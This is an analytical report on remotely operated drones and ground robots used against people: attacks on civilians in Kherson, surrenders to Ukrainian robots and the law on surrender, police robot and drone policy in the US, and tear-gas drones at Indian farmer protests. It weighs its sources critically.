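Automatic guidance in the final approach also makes jamming less useful. The operator marks a target in the video, and software keeps the drone heading towards it even if the radio link fails. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon system, but once the link is gone, the operator can no longer call off the attack if the target turns out to be a child. The software may also lose its target behind a tree or switch to something that looks similar. Camouflage that confuses image recognition might help at this stage, but it would not stop the operator from choosing the target.

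Both of the Commission's reports attribute the attacks they investigated to operators watching live video, and neither mentions optical fibre or automatic guidance. The casualties in those reports are therefore evidence of what fairly simple drones can do.

Attempts to cut off the supply of drones had limited success. DJI, the Chinese company whose quadcopters appear most often in the videos from 2024, said it had suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. China restricted exports of certain drones in 2023 and 2024. Russian units still had DJI drones in 2025 and were also using more Russian-made drones that explode on impact.

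### The cost of attack and protection

Small drones are cheap, but there are few reliable figures for comparing their cost with the cost of protection. The introduction to a Human Rights Watch podcast mentions a $200 quadcopter without explaining the figure, which is very low for a drone with a good camera. The price of one drone is also a poor measure of the cost of an attack, because a quadcopter that drops its explosive can be reused, one that explodes on impact cannot, and both need trained operators. The cost of a protective net depends on its upkeep and on how many attacks it stops.

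The available evidence shows how hard it is to protect civilians more clearly than how much protection costs. The head of an ambulance service in the Kherson region told the Commission that one repaired ambulance had operated for only 12 days in July 2025 before a drone damaged it again. A man in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region said drones would arrive within 15 to 20 minutes if their operators saw anyone repairing damage. The city had to protect every journey from attackers who could concentrate on one ambulance or repair crew at a time.

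### The truce of October 2026

Russia and Ukraine agreed to a local ceasefire from 27 October to 1 November 2026 so that aid could reach Oleshky, a Russian-occupied city across the river from Kherson where about 2,000 people remained. OHCHR had reported that short-range drones were preventing evacuations and deliveries in Russian-held territory too. Officials from both countries said there had been no violations in the first 30 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A ceasefire in a Ukrainian city is holding, officials say* (2026).

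Farrell reported that the governor's daily updates for Kherson recorded no attacks and no casualties. Thousands of residents came back to see their homes, and one of them sat in a traffic jam for the first time in years. City workers repaired equipment that drones had kept them from reaching. Negotiation between governments had stopped the attacks, which the man with the grey hair could not do by raising his hands. The drones and their operators were presumably still across the river, and people could walk about because commanders had decided not to attack.

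The truce explains only part of that month's fall in casualties. Attacks with all types of weapons killed 16 people and injured 202 in Kherson in September, compared with 6 killed and 105 injured in October. At September's rate, five quiet days would have meant about 36 fewer casualties, roughly a third of the reduction. The September and October figures may also cover slightly different areas.

Russian drones had been dropping landmines on the right bank for years, and the mines remained dangerous during the ceasefire. On 28 October, the second day of the ceasefire, one of the mines killed Volodymyr Obertas, a press officer for the Ukrainian marines.

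## Armed ground robots and surrendering soldiers in Ukraine

On 27 January 2026, the Ukrainian arms company DevDroid published a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to one of its ground robots. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes the men coming out of a badly damaged building in white winter camouflage and approaching the robot one by one with their hands up. They took off their gear and lay down next to it. One seemed to be covered in blood. The robot, a Droid TW-7.62, is about the size of a washing machine and carries a machine gun.

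The men in the video were soldiers who became unarmed only when they surrendered, while most of the people drone operators hunted in Kherson were unarmed from the start. The video therefore shows people obeying a machine, which the Kherson attacks did not show.

### What the robot sensed and who controlled it

The Droid's software can detect people, lock on to them and track them, and its computer helps aim the gun, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that DevDroid had fitted its ground robots with several cameras, including thermal imagers, to help operators spot people from farther away. The three men walked into plain view, so an ordinary camera would have been enough to see them surrender.

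Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) describes the robot as autonomous. But dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* reported that DevDroid itself wrote that its operators had completed the mission remotely. The software may have helped the operator find and follow the men, but a person decided whether to shoot.

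Other machines, and probably other people, also took part. Tangermann (2026), in *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*, noticed a separate drone that appeared to be watching the men. Oleh Fedoryshyn, DevDroid's head of research and development, suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby and that aerial drones were supporting the robot, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. He could not be sure because Ukrainian units do not give the company full details of their operations. DevDroid also presented the surrender as the end of an assault by unmanned systems, so the men may have given up because of explosions they had already survived rather than because an armed robot was waiting outside.

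### Earlier surrenders to machines

Soldiers had surrendered to unmanned aircraft long before this. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a small drone that the US Navy was using to direct its guns. In Ukraine, a Russian conscript followed a drone out of his trench in 2023, and by August 2024 Ukrainian forces were using drones with speakers and microphones to arrange surrenders, as DroneXL (2026) reported. DroneXL also credited drone guidance with more than 4,000 surrenders arranged through a Ukrainian hotline. That number may be too high, because the hotline's website says only that several thousand soldiers have surrendered voluntarily and does not attribute them all to drones.

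Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced the first surrender involving a ground robot on 9 July 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up the entrance to a Russian dugout. A second ground robot was approaching when the surviving soldiers surrendered to avoid another explosion. Aerial drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) instead reported that the ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and that 17 men came out. The brigade's post, as quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026), does not mention a rocket or say how many men surrendered.

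In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had for the first time taken a position and prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Defense One said he meant the July 2025 action, although 404 Media thought it unclear which mission he meant. If Defense One is right, news outlets reported the same surrender as a first in both 2025 and 2026. Zelensky's description also fits the July 2025 attack better than the capture, because Ukrainian soldiers were waiting to take the men prisoner.

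### The robot that held a position for 45 days

By mid-January 2026, reports were circulating that a ground robot had held a frontline position for 45 days. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes this to the Third Army Corps and a Droid TW 12.7, which has a heavier machine gun than the robot in the video. Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, explained that the robot held the position for two days at a time and had to go back to recharge and reload. The 45 days would therefore have meant about 22 outings.

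How impressive this is depends on how often Russian soldiers attacked and on who or what covered the position while the robot was away. The account comes from the Ukrainian military, and the Lowy Institute described it only as reported. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, thought ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry. A robot's machine gun can stop people from crossing a field, but someone still has to search cellars and repair trenches.

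The corps's commander, Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky, is more optimistic. He has argued that units using ground robots heavily could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer, which would still leave at least a fifth of the infantry in place.

### Supply missions and combat missions

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a total of 111,377 from January to August. Most of these missions delivered ammunition, food and water or evacuated wounded soldiers. UNITED24 Media reported only dozens of assaults by robots with gun turrets. Even 100 assaults would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total, so the mission count is good evidence that the army relies on ground robots for transport,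 but little evidence of how well they fight.

No one has independently verified the ministry's count, but orders for robots are also rising quickly. El Español's *Ucrania cambia las normas de la guerra* (2026) reported 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias (about €252 million) and a government target of at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. Axe's *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026) reported that some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars.

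A few accounts of combat show how the robots work with aerial drones. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) described an attack on five Russian soldiers who had taken over small buildings north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots that carried heavy machine guns. After a separate attack in the Zaporizhzhia region, farther south, a Ukrainian drone commander said that Russian soldiers had reported machine-gun fire in intercepted radio messages but gave no sign of knowing that robots were shooting. One man ran for a building and an aerial drone hit him, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieré*. The ground robots supplied steady fire, while the drones could see and follow anyone who moved.

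The largest number of deaths attributed to one robot is much less certain. LB.ua's *Ukrainian military shows how they destroyed a Russian position using a UGV* (2026) reports a claim by DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer, that operators drove a Droid up to a building in August and killed around 20 Russian soldiers. DevDroid benefits from such a story, and a video of a robot firing into a building cannot show how many people died inside.

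### Operation Vivaldi

The largest number of prisoners claimed comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the eastern town of Lyman that began in March 2026. By the end of September, the Third Army Corps was reporting more than 250 captured Russians. In the headlines, much of the credit went to machines. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) described robots dropped behind enemy lines and armoured personnel carriers full of explosives.

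According to 24ur's *Vivaldi prinesel preobrat na fronti*, Biletsky said that the Ukrainians had placed heavily armed robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian defences and controlled them from distant command posts. Axe reported that large eight-rotor drones carried the robots there. Delivery by air partly solves the problem of reaching people, because the robots do not have to cross the mines and craters in between. Jauns.lv's *Более 250 российских военных сдались в плен* reported that other robots cleared mines from more than 30 kilometres of road in two nights, which the military commentator Oleksandr Kovalenko estimated would have taken two companies of engineers about two weeks.

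Hunger may have done more than robots to make the Russians surrender. The corps's chief of staff said the captured units had been surrounded without enough food or water, according to NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi* reports that prisoners described eating nettles and tree bark, drinking rainwater and being threatened by their own commanders. They spoke on their captors' video, so they may not have been free to say anything else. Still, the corps had little reason to invent an explanation that gave its robots less credit.

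Robots and drones could have contributed to the hunger by making supply routes too dangerous to use. But infantry also fought in the operation. UA.News' *Ukrainian military reports regaining 277 km² during Vivaldi* describes small assault groups advancing while drones attacked dugouts that were too dangerous for soldiers to enter first. Commanders admitted that it would be hard to coordinate so many systems again.

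The figure of 250 is also uncertain. NV's source placed all of these captures in the third phase of the operation, while Interfax-Ukraine counted them across the first three phases. CNN could not verify the video or the number. The territorial gains are better supported, because analysts outside the Ukrainian army also recorded changes in the front line, and prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the losses. None of this shows how many of the prisoners surrendered to a machine. The video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding them as they walk through a forest.

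### The assault by 28 robots

Russian drones reportedly defeated a much larger robot attack soon afterwards. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) dates it to 28 October, and Axe to 30 October or slightly earlier. The footage began to circulate only in November. According to a Russian military channel, 18 of the robots carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. Russian forces spotted them on the way and attacked them with drones that exploded on impact and others that dropped munitions.

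The Russian side supplied both the number of robots and the result, and it had as much reason to advertise a victory as DevDroid had to advertise a surrender. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. Axe treated it as an entirely robotic assault, but Defence24 reported that the role of Ukrainian infantry and aerial drones was still unclear. The edited video does not show whether any robots got close enough to fire.

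If the Russian account is broadly right, the main difference between these soldiers and the three men in January was equipment. The soldiers could see the robots coming and destroy them from a distance, which the men in the ruined building apparently no longer had the equipment to do.

### What changes when the operator is safe

A soldier who approaches a man with raised hands may die if the surrender is a trick. Ukraine has reported cases in which Russian soldiers pretended to surrender and then set off grenades. Fedoryshyn said that a man who did this to a robot would destroy only metal. If, hypothetically, one surrender in twenty were a trap and a robot cost $30,000, sending robots would cost an average of $1,500 per surrender. Almost any army would choose that over a one-in-twenty chance of a soldier being hurt or killed.

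The operator can therefore be patient. He can leave the robot outside a building until its battery runs low, drive it up to a doorway or let the people inside shoot first. They can damage the robot, but they cannot frighten it and probably cannot reach him. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a description of such a robot as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". It needs no food or shelter, and no family loses a relative if it is destroyed.

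A frightened soldier may kill a surrendering man because he suspects a trap. A remote operator has much less reason to do so, but safety does not make anyone merciful. The Russian operator who bombed a grey-haired man near Antonivka as the man held up his hands was also safe. Safety can also lead to more attacks, because fear holds soldiers back. An officer who would not risk ten men to attack a house may readily risk two robots, so the people inside may face an attack that would otherwise not have happened.

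Even when a robot goes in alone, Ukrainian crews are still in danger because they have to bring it forward, load it, recover it and repair it, often within reach of Russian drones. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remotely operated robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives if the robot is destroyed.

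### Radio links, terrain and batteries

A ground robot is harder to control than an aerial drone because its antenna is close to the ground. The radio signal reaches it both directly and by reflection off the ground, and over long distances the two waves nearly cancel each other out. On flat ground, the power that arrives is then roughly proportional to

h₁²h₂²/d⁴

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas and d is the distance between them. Doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the power, compared with a quarter in open air. Raising the operator's antenna from 2 metres to 20 makes the signal 100 times stronger, but the robot cannot carry a tall mast without becoming easier to see. Crews use relay drones and Starlink satellite terminals to avoid the problem. The Lowy Institute reported that they still need backups for when the signal fails or the enemy jams it.

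Driving a ground robot also takes more attention than flying an aerial drone, which can fly itself to a chosen point and reconnect after a short break in the signal. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, told reporters that ground robots need constant attention and that he did not think autonomous navigation was reliable enough yet. The robot's camera is low to the ground, so the operator often depends on an aerial drone crew to tell him what is beyond the next ditch.

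Most ground robots have wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair, but unlike people on foot they cannot climb a ladder or get over a high wall. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. When several robots travel together, a lookout who spots one is likely to spot the others and call in drones against all of them. The chance that at least one robot in a group of 28 gets through is therefore lower than the 99.8 per cent (1 − 0.8²⁸) it would be if each robot's fate were independent.

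This weakens Axe's argument that the next 28 robots might succeed because Ukraine can build so many. More robots will help if the defenders run out of drones, but much less if the defenders can always see the robots coming. The attack drones are probably also much cheaper than the robots they destroy.

Batteries and wear limit how long a robot can operate. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian unit drove a single Termit, a tracked supply robot, for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month. Trips averaged almost five hours, which is long enough to deliver supplies or to drive to a house and wait for someone to come out, but far too short to guard a town without many replacements and a nearby workshop.

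### The law on surrender

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of combat). This protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

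The words "should recognise" mean that an operator cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to look at the screen. The law does not require an attacker to offer soldiers a chance to surrender before opening fire, so a surprise attack by robots may be lawful. But it forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors. It also forbids soldiers to pretend to surrender in order to kill, partly because each such trick makes later genuine surrenders more dangerous.

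Lawyers disagree about surrender to a machine that has no troops nearby. The US military's law of war manual protects people who surrender only if the other side can feasibly accept their surrender. Someone could use this condition to justify shooting people whom a drone cannot take prisoner. But Additional Protocol I requires captors who cannot evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. That rule suggests that a lack of guards does not justify killing people who surrender.

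The Third Geneva Convention also protects prisoners from public curiosity. Most of the evidence for surrenders to robots comes from videos, and publishing them may therefore break the law if they show the men's faces.

### How a machine can miss a surrender

Software that detects people may draw the same box around a surrendering man as around an attacking one. A programmer could train it to recognise raised arms, but would then have to decide how much evidence of surrender should stop it from firing. If raised arms were always enough, soldiers could fake surrender to get close with a grenade, but requiring more evidence would mean shooting some people who had really surrendered. Even if the software recognised 95 per cent of genuine surrenders, it would miss 12 or 13 people out of 250.

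A robot can hold fire when it is unclear whether a soldier is surrendering, since holding fire by mistake endangers only the robot. Whether it does depends on the people who program it and on how much they mind losing it.

Wounded people are harder still to recognise. An unconscious man cannot raise his hands, and he may look much the same on a thermal imager as a man lying in ambush. A human operator has the same difficulty, but he can watch for longer, ask a drone crew for another view or call out through a loudspeaker. If the radio link fails, a remotely operated gun stops firing because nobody can command it, but an autonomous weapon system could keep firing without anyone seeing that its target had surrendered. People facing a silent robot may not know which kind it is or whether anyone is watching them.

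Even a robot that recognises a surrender can do little to accept it. It has no hands to search a prisoner, tie a bandage or take away a hidden grenade. If it leaves to recharge, the prisoners can pick up their weapons again. The prisoners may also have to walk through an area where their own side's drones attack anything that moves. In January 2026, Ukrainian special forces used a Droid ground robot to carry a Russian prisoner away from the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026). Soldiers had captured him beforehand, and other soldiers took charge of him on arrival.

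## Robots and drones that police use against people

In July 2016, Dallas police became the first in the United States to deliberately kill someone with a robot. An officer controlled it remotely, as Ukrainian crews control theirs. But police need a stronger reason to kill than soldiers do. A soldier may attack a sleeping enemy, while US police may generally use deadly force only against someone who threatens to seriously harm them or others.

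### Dallas, 2016

On the evening of 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police during a march against police brutality, killing five officers and wounding several more. Investigators said he was upset by recent police shootings of black men, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Officers cornered him inside a college building and tried to negotiate. Senior commanders then agreed to use a bomb disposal robot to carry an explosive to him, and the blast killed him, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*.

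David Brown, the police chief, said soon afterwards that he had decided to use the robot because negotiations had failed, according to the Texas radio station KFYO. He also said police had seen no other option. Johnson had already killed five people, and officers who went in to arrest him would have risked being shot.

The justification is weaker on timing. Johnson was cornered, so police might have been able to keep their distance and wait. Whether waiting was safe depended on whom he could still shoot from there and what he had told the negotiators. Outsiders could not check either point because the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

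A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, declined to charge the officers in January 2018. Prosecutors have to present every police shooting to a grand jury, so the review did not mean they suspected a crime. The decision also did not establish when police may kill someone by robot, since a grand jury doesn't set rules for later cases.

Johnson had a gun, but he could not harm whoever was steering the robot. Officers had already found him, and the robot mainly helped by reaching him without putting them in his line of fire.

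### San Francisco, 2022

Brown had improvised, whereas San Francisco's police sought permission in advance, after a 2021 state law required California police departments to list their military equipment and explain its uses. The city's draft policy, quoted by Symon (2022) in the California Globe, said that robots "shall not be utilized outside of training and simulations, criminal apprehensions" and several other situations. Since "criminal apprehensions" could cover almost any arrest, the separate conditions for deadly force mattered more. Someone's life had to be in imminent danger, and the danger had to outweigh any other available use of force. The city's Board of Supervisors added that officers must first try or rule out alternatives, and that only a few senior officers could authorise a killing.

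The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott called deadly force by robot "a last resort option" and said that mass violence was becoming more common. A written policy also had the advantage of settling before an emergency who could give the order.

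Opponents thought letting police kill people with robots would make such killings normal. Valrey (2022) reported in *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* that Supervisors Dean Preston and Hillary Ronen led a rally of about a hundred people outside City Hall. Supervisor Gordon Mar changed his mind because he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

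An article in the magazine Reason (2020) had already made a broader version of this objection, warning that police robots could spread to routine work as SWAT teams had. American police created these heavily armed tactical units for hostage situations, barricades and violent riots, but fewer than one in ten SWAT raids now involve such dangers. That history is a good reason to distrust a policy that relies on the words "last resort", though a robot that can kill only with a senior officer's approval would be harder to use casually than a SWAT team.

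On 6 December the board reversed itself and barred police from using robots to kill. *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) reported a unanimous vote, while *Killer Police Robots Won’t Be Coming to SF After All* (Wynkoop) reported a vote of eight to three. They may have been describing different votes at the same meeting. The ban was provisional. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the question would go back to committee and that the amended legislation needed a second vote. Police in nearby Oakland had also sought permission for armed robots that autumn, then dropped the request.

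### Force without danger to the officer

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, set out the main legal difficulty in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). The Fourth Amendment requires police force to be "objectively reasonable" from the point of view of an officer at the scene. Courts give officers considerable leeway because they often have to make split-second decisions while afraid for their lives. An officer may lawfully kill someone who turns out to have been harmless if the mistake was reasonable.

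Neither reason for this leeway applies well to a remote operator, who is in no danger and may have plenty of time. If a suspect shoots at a robot, the immediate harm is to property. Joh argued that if the law treats robots only as property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people.

*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) proposes deciding which existing rules should apply to robots by separating rules that restrict police from rules that give them extra powers. It argues that a warrant requirement should apply to a robot as much as to an officer, because an unjustified search does the same harm either way. But police are allowed to pat down a suspect for weapons mainly so that they can protect themselves, so a robot has little need of that power. The judges in Denson's case reasoned similarly when they accepted that a radar scan could remove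 the safety justification for searching a house.

This reasoning raises the threshold for force only when nobody except the robot is in danger. The law also allows police to use force to protect other people, so the operator's safety is irrelevant if a gunman is about to shoot a hostage.

Dallas was a harder case because the people most obviously at risk were other officers, and some of that risk would have arisen only if Brown had sent them in. If police could count any danger they might choose to face, they could justify killing almost any armed man who refused to come out. The test should therefore be whether they had to act rather than wait for Johnson to surrender. Brown's decision could still be justified if Johnson was in a position to shoot more people. US courts generally don't require officers to choose the least forceful option, so a safer alternative would not by itself have made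 the killing unlawful.

The best reply to these worries is that distance could reduce violence. Like the crews of Ukraine's armed ground robots, a police operator at a distance can wait, which leaves time for a negotiator. Isaacs and colleagues point out that officers often cannot use a Taser, which delivers an electric shock, against an armed person because they would have to get too close. A robot could get close enough. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot in 2016 to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker without killing him. In Chula Vista, California, after a caller reported a man waving a gun, a drone operator saw that the object was a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way to him.

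Distance may also make force easier to use. Isaacs and colleagues warned that an operator may see the target as a figure on a screen, and that people may feel less responsible when several of them watch and decide together. They added that a group might also make calmer decisions, and called for more research. In 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that officers already face few consequences for using force on people in front of them, and that pressing a button would be much easier emotionally and physically.

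Both effects could occur together, because the total force used depends on how often police send robots as well as on what the operators do. Suppose, with invented figures, that police seriously injure someone in 10 of 100 stand-offs a year, and that robots cut this to 5. If police then send armed robots to 500 routine calls that used to end peacefully, and seriously injure someone in 2 per cent of them, they add 10 injuries. The total rises from 10 to 15 even though stand-offs have become safer. A rule that confined armed robots to stand-offs would keep the benefit, but SWAT teams show how hard such a rule is to maintain.

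In these examples, a person decides whether to use force. The Chinese AnBot, which Joh described in 2016, could patrol by itself but used its arm and an electric riot-control tool only on an operator's command. She favoured a ban on police robots that use force autonomously, at least until there were rules on control, security and accountability. She added that human approval might not be enough if the person approving the force could not understand why the machine had recommended it.

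### Tear gas from drones

Police can use drones against a crowd without identifying anyone in it. On 13 February 2024, thousands of Indian farmers set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Haryana's security forces blocked the road at Shambhu, on the state's border with Punjab, and fired tear gas at the farmers. A drone dropped some of the shells, according to Udayavani's *‘Delhi Chalo’: Farmers try to break through road blocks* (2024). Some protesters threw stones and tried to break through the barriers, but the gas also affected people who did neither.

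It is not entirely clear who operated the drones. Deccan Herald attributed the launchers to a paramilitary unit that had introduced them in 2022. A Haryana police official said the state had used drones from a company it owns, according to Scroll, an Indian news site. Both accounts could be true if the state supplied the drones and the paramilitary unit supplied the launchers.

A medical camp treated at least 400 people for injuries and illnesses. The People's Archive of Rural India, a journalism project, reported that water cannons, tear gas shells and pellets had injured more than 100 protesters, three of whom lost their eyesight or an eye. These figures cover all the weapons, so they don't show how many people the drones hurt. The news site Thred reported that one protester, Jaspal Singh, said a shell from a drone hit him while he was standing half a kilometre from the barrier. He lost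 consciousness for a few minutes and had a wound on his right leg.

His account shows two ways in which a drone changes the use of tear gas. It can reach people far behind the front of a crowd, who may have stayed back to avoid trouble. It also drops the shell from above, at a speed of roughly

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and h is the height. A shell that falls 30 metres hits the ground at about 24 metres per second, or 87 kilometres an hour, if air resistance is small. The shell itself can therefore injure someone, whatever the gas does.

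Scroll reported that the farmers first thought the drones were only filming them. They soon began flying hundreds of kites to tangle the drones' rotors in the strings, a defence that nobody in Kherson is known to have used. One farmer told The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, that it had worked. Other farmers covered the shells with wet sacks or used makeshift fans to blow the gas back towards the police. The accounts of success come from the protesters themselves and do not include a reliable count of drones brought down. Even so, a kite string is a plausible defence against a low, slow drone with exposed rotors, but it would be much less useful to someone alone or at night.

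A district official in Punjab also wrote to his counterpart in Haryana asking him not to send drones across the state border, as Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reported. The protesters thus had some support from a government with its own police.

Before Shambhu, Israeli forces had dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. People still controlled the drones in both places, so an operator could have refused, as officers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. But a few operators can gas a large crowd, so a commander needs fewer people to cooperate.

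### Drones that answer emergency calls

Most American police drones carry cameras and no weapons. By late 2023 more than 1,400 US police agencies had drones, according to Axios' *NOPD to begin using drones* (2023). Chula Vista began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, an approach called "drone as first responder". Its drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground. Operators closed nearly a quarter of drone calls without sending a patrol.

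Other cities have followed. Oceanside, also in California, added two drones in September 2026 after a trial that halved response times for its most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had 31 drones and 24 licensed pilots by January. BGR's *A New Police Drone From Lockheed Martin Is Out* reported that the newest could fly for four hours with a thermal camera. That is far longer than a racing drone can fly, and long enough to follow someone on foot across a city. Federal rules have generally required pilots to keep their drones in sight, but 225 agencies had exemptions by 2023.

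Response times are a limited measure of success. A drone that arrives in four minutes can send back video, but it cannot stop a fight or treat a wound. The Chula Vista and Oceanside figures also come from police programmes, which have an incentive to show results. A better test would compare injuries, arrests and uses of force on similar calls with and without a drone.

Knightscope's claims about its patrol robots show why independent checks matter. The company claimed that its machines had cut crime reports by 46 per cent and raised arrests by 27 per cent in Huntington Park, California, but Isaacs and colleagues noted that the city's police chief could point to few arrests that resulted from the robot. It had helped police investigate people who vandalised it or tipped it over. Guariglia told 404 Media that drones had not solved any problem in policing either. That goes too far if the Chula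 Vista drone kept officers from mistaking a lighter for a gun, though one good outcome does not show that a whole programme is worth its cost.

### Rules on arming them

A 2018 federal law prohibits anyone from flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. The definition covers things that can readily cause death or serious injury, so it may not include pepper spray. The law does not apply to ground robots. In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues counted only seven states that had addressed weapons on drones, and found hardly any regulation of police ground robots.

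New Orleans shows how easily a local rule can change. Its police manual of February 2024 banned weapons on drones. A version dated 21 June 2026 banned them only "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police". New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026) still prohibited the use of specialised weapons against protesters, so the change would not have allowed police to gas a demonstration. On 24 June the city council voted 4–3 to pay for more drones. On 1 July, after the activist group Eye on Surveillance drew attention to the wording, the department replaced it with a complete ban. It told 404 Media that the June version was a draft and that it would not arm its drones.

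Around the start of September, Eye on Surveillance called for the city to suspend the drone programme, and council member Lesli Harris wanted data on whether drones were filming homes and courtyards. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick defended the programme, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026).

Some schools are already testing drones that use force, though a private company operates them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado would have them that year. Blad (2026) reported that Deltona High School in Florida planned to install 39, and described the approach as unproven. When a teacher raises the alarm, a remote pilot can fly a drone to the attacker within about 15 seconds. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against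 active shooters* (2025), the company's chief executive said the drone would first sound a siren and order the person to surrender, then use pepper spray. The drones can also ram people.

The legal case for force is much clearer here than in Dallas, because an attacker in a school is an immediate danger to the children. But a pilot could mistake a frightened pupil for the attacker, or spray a corridor that pupils need to escape through. Georgia's trial runs until June 2027, according to the news site The Current (2026).

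### Manufacturers' pledges

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The pledge did not bind their competitors, and Ghost Robotics had already demonstrated a robot with a gun. Manufacturers also struggle to control what customers do after the sale. The robot in Dallas was designed for bomb disposal, but police turned it into a weapon.

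Skydio, a leading American supplier of police drones, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from doing so. He argued that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. Bry was discussing the military, but Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, thought the remarks signalled a more permissive attitude towards customers in general. Guariglia also argued that company ethics currently restrain police more than law does. That claim underrates the federal ban on armed drones, but it fairly describes ground robots in places with no rules of their own.

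In June 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers to stop mass shootings. Most of its ethics board resigned in protest, and the company paused the plan. A year later it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones could carry a device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to disorient people, as The Markup (2023) reported.

On 9 November 2026 Police1 reported that Axon would become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion. According to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026), Axon, which will sell the drones, said they had cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65 per cent.

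## A test in which marines hid from a detection system

In Kherson, a human operator had to spot each person in the video. Software can do this instead, but it can miss people any guard would notice. In one test, eight US marines got past a detection system using tricks that included somersaults, a cardboard box and part of a tree.

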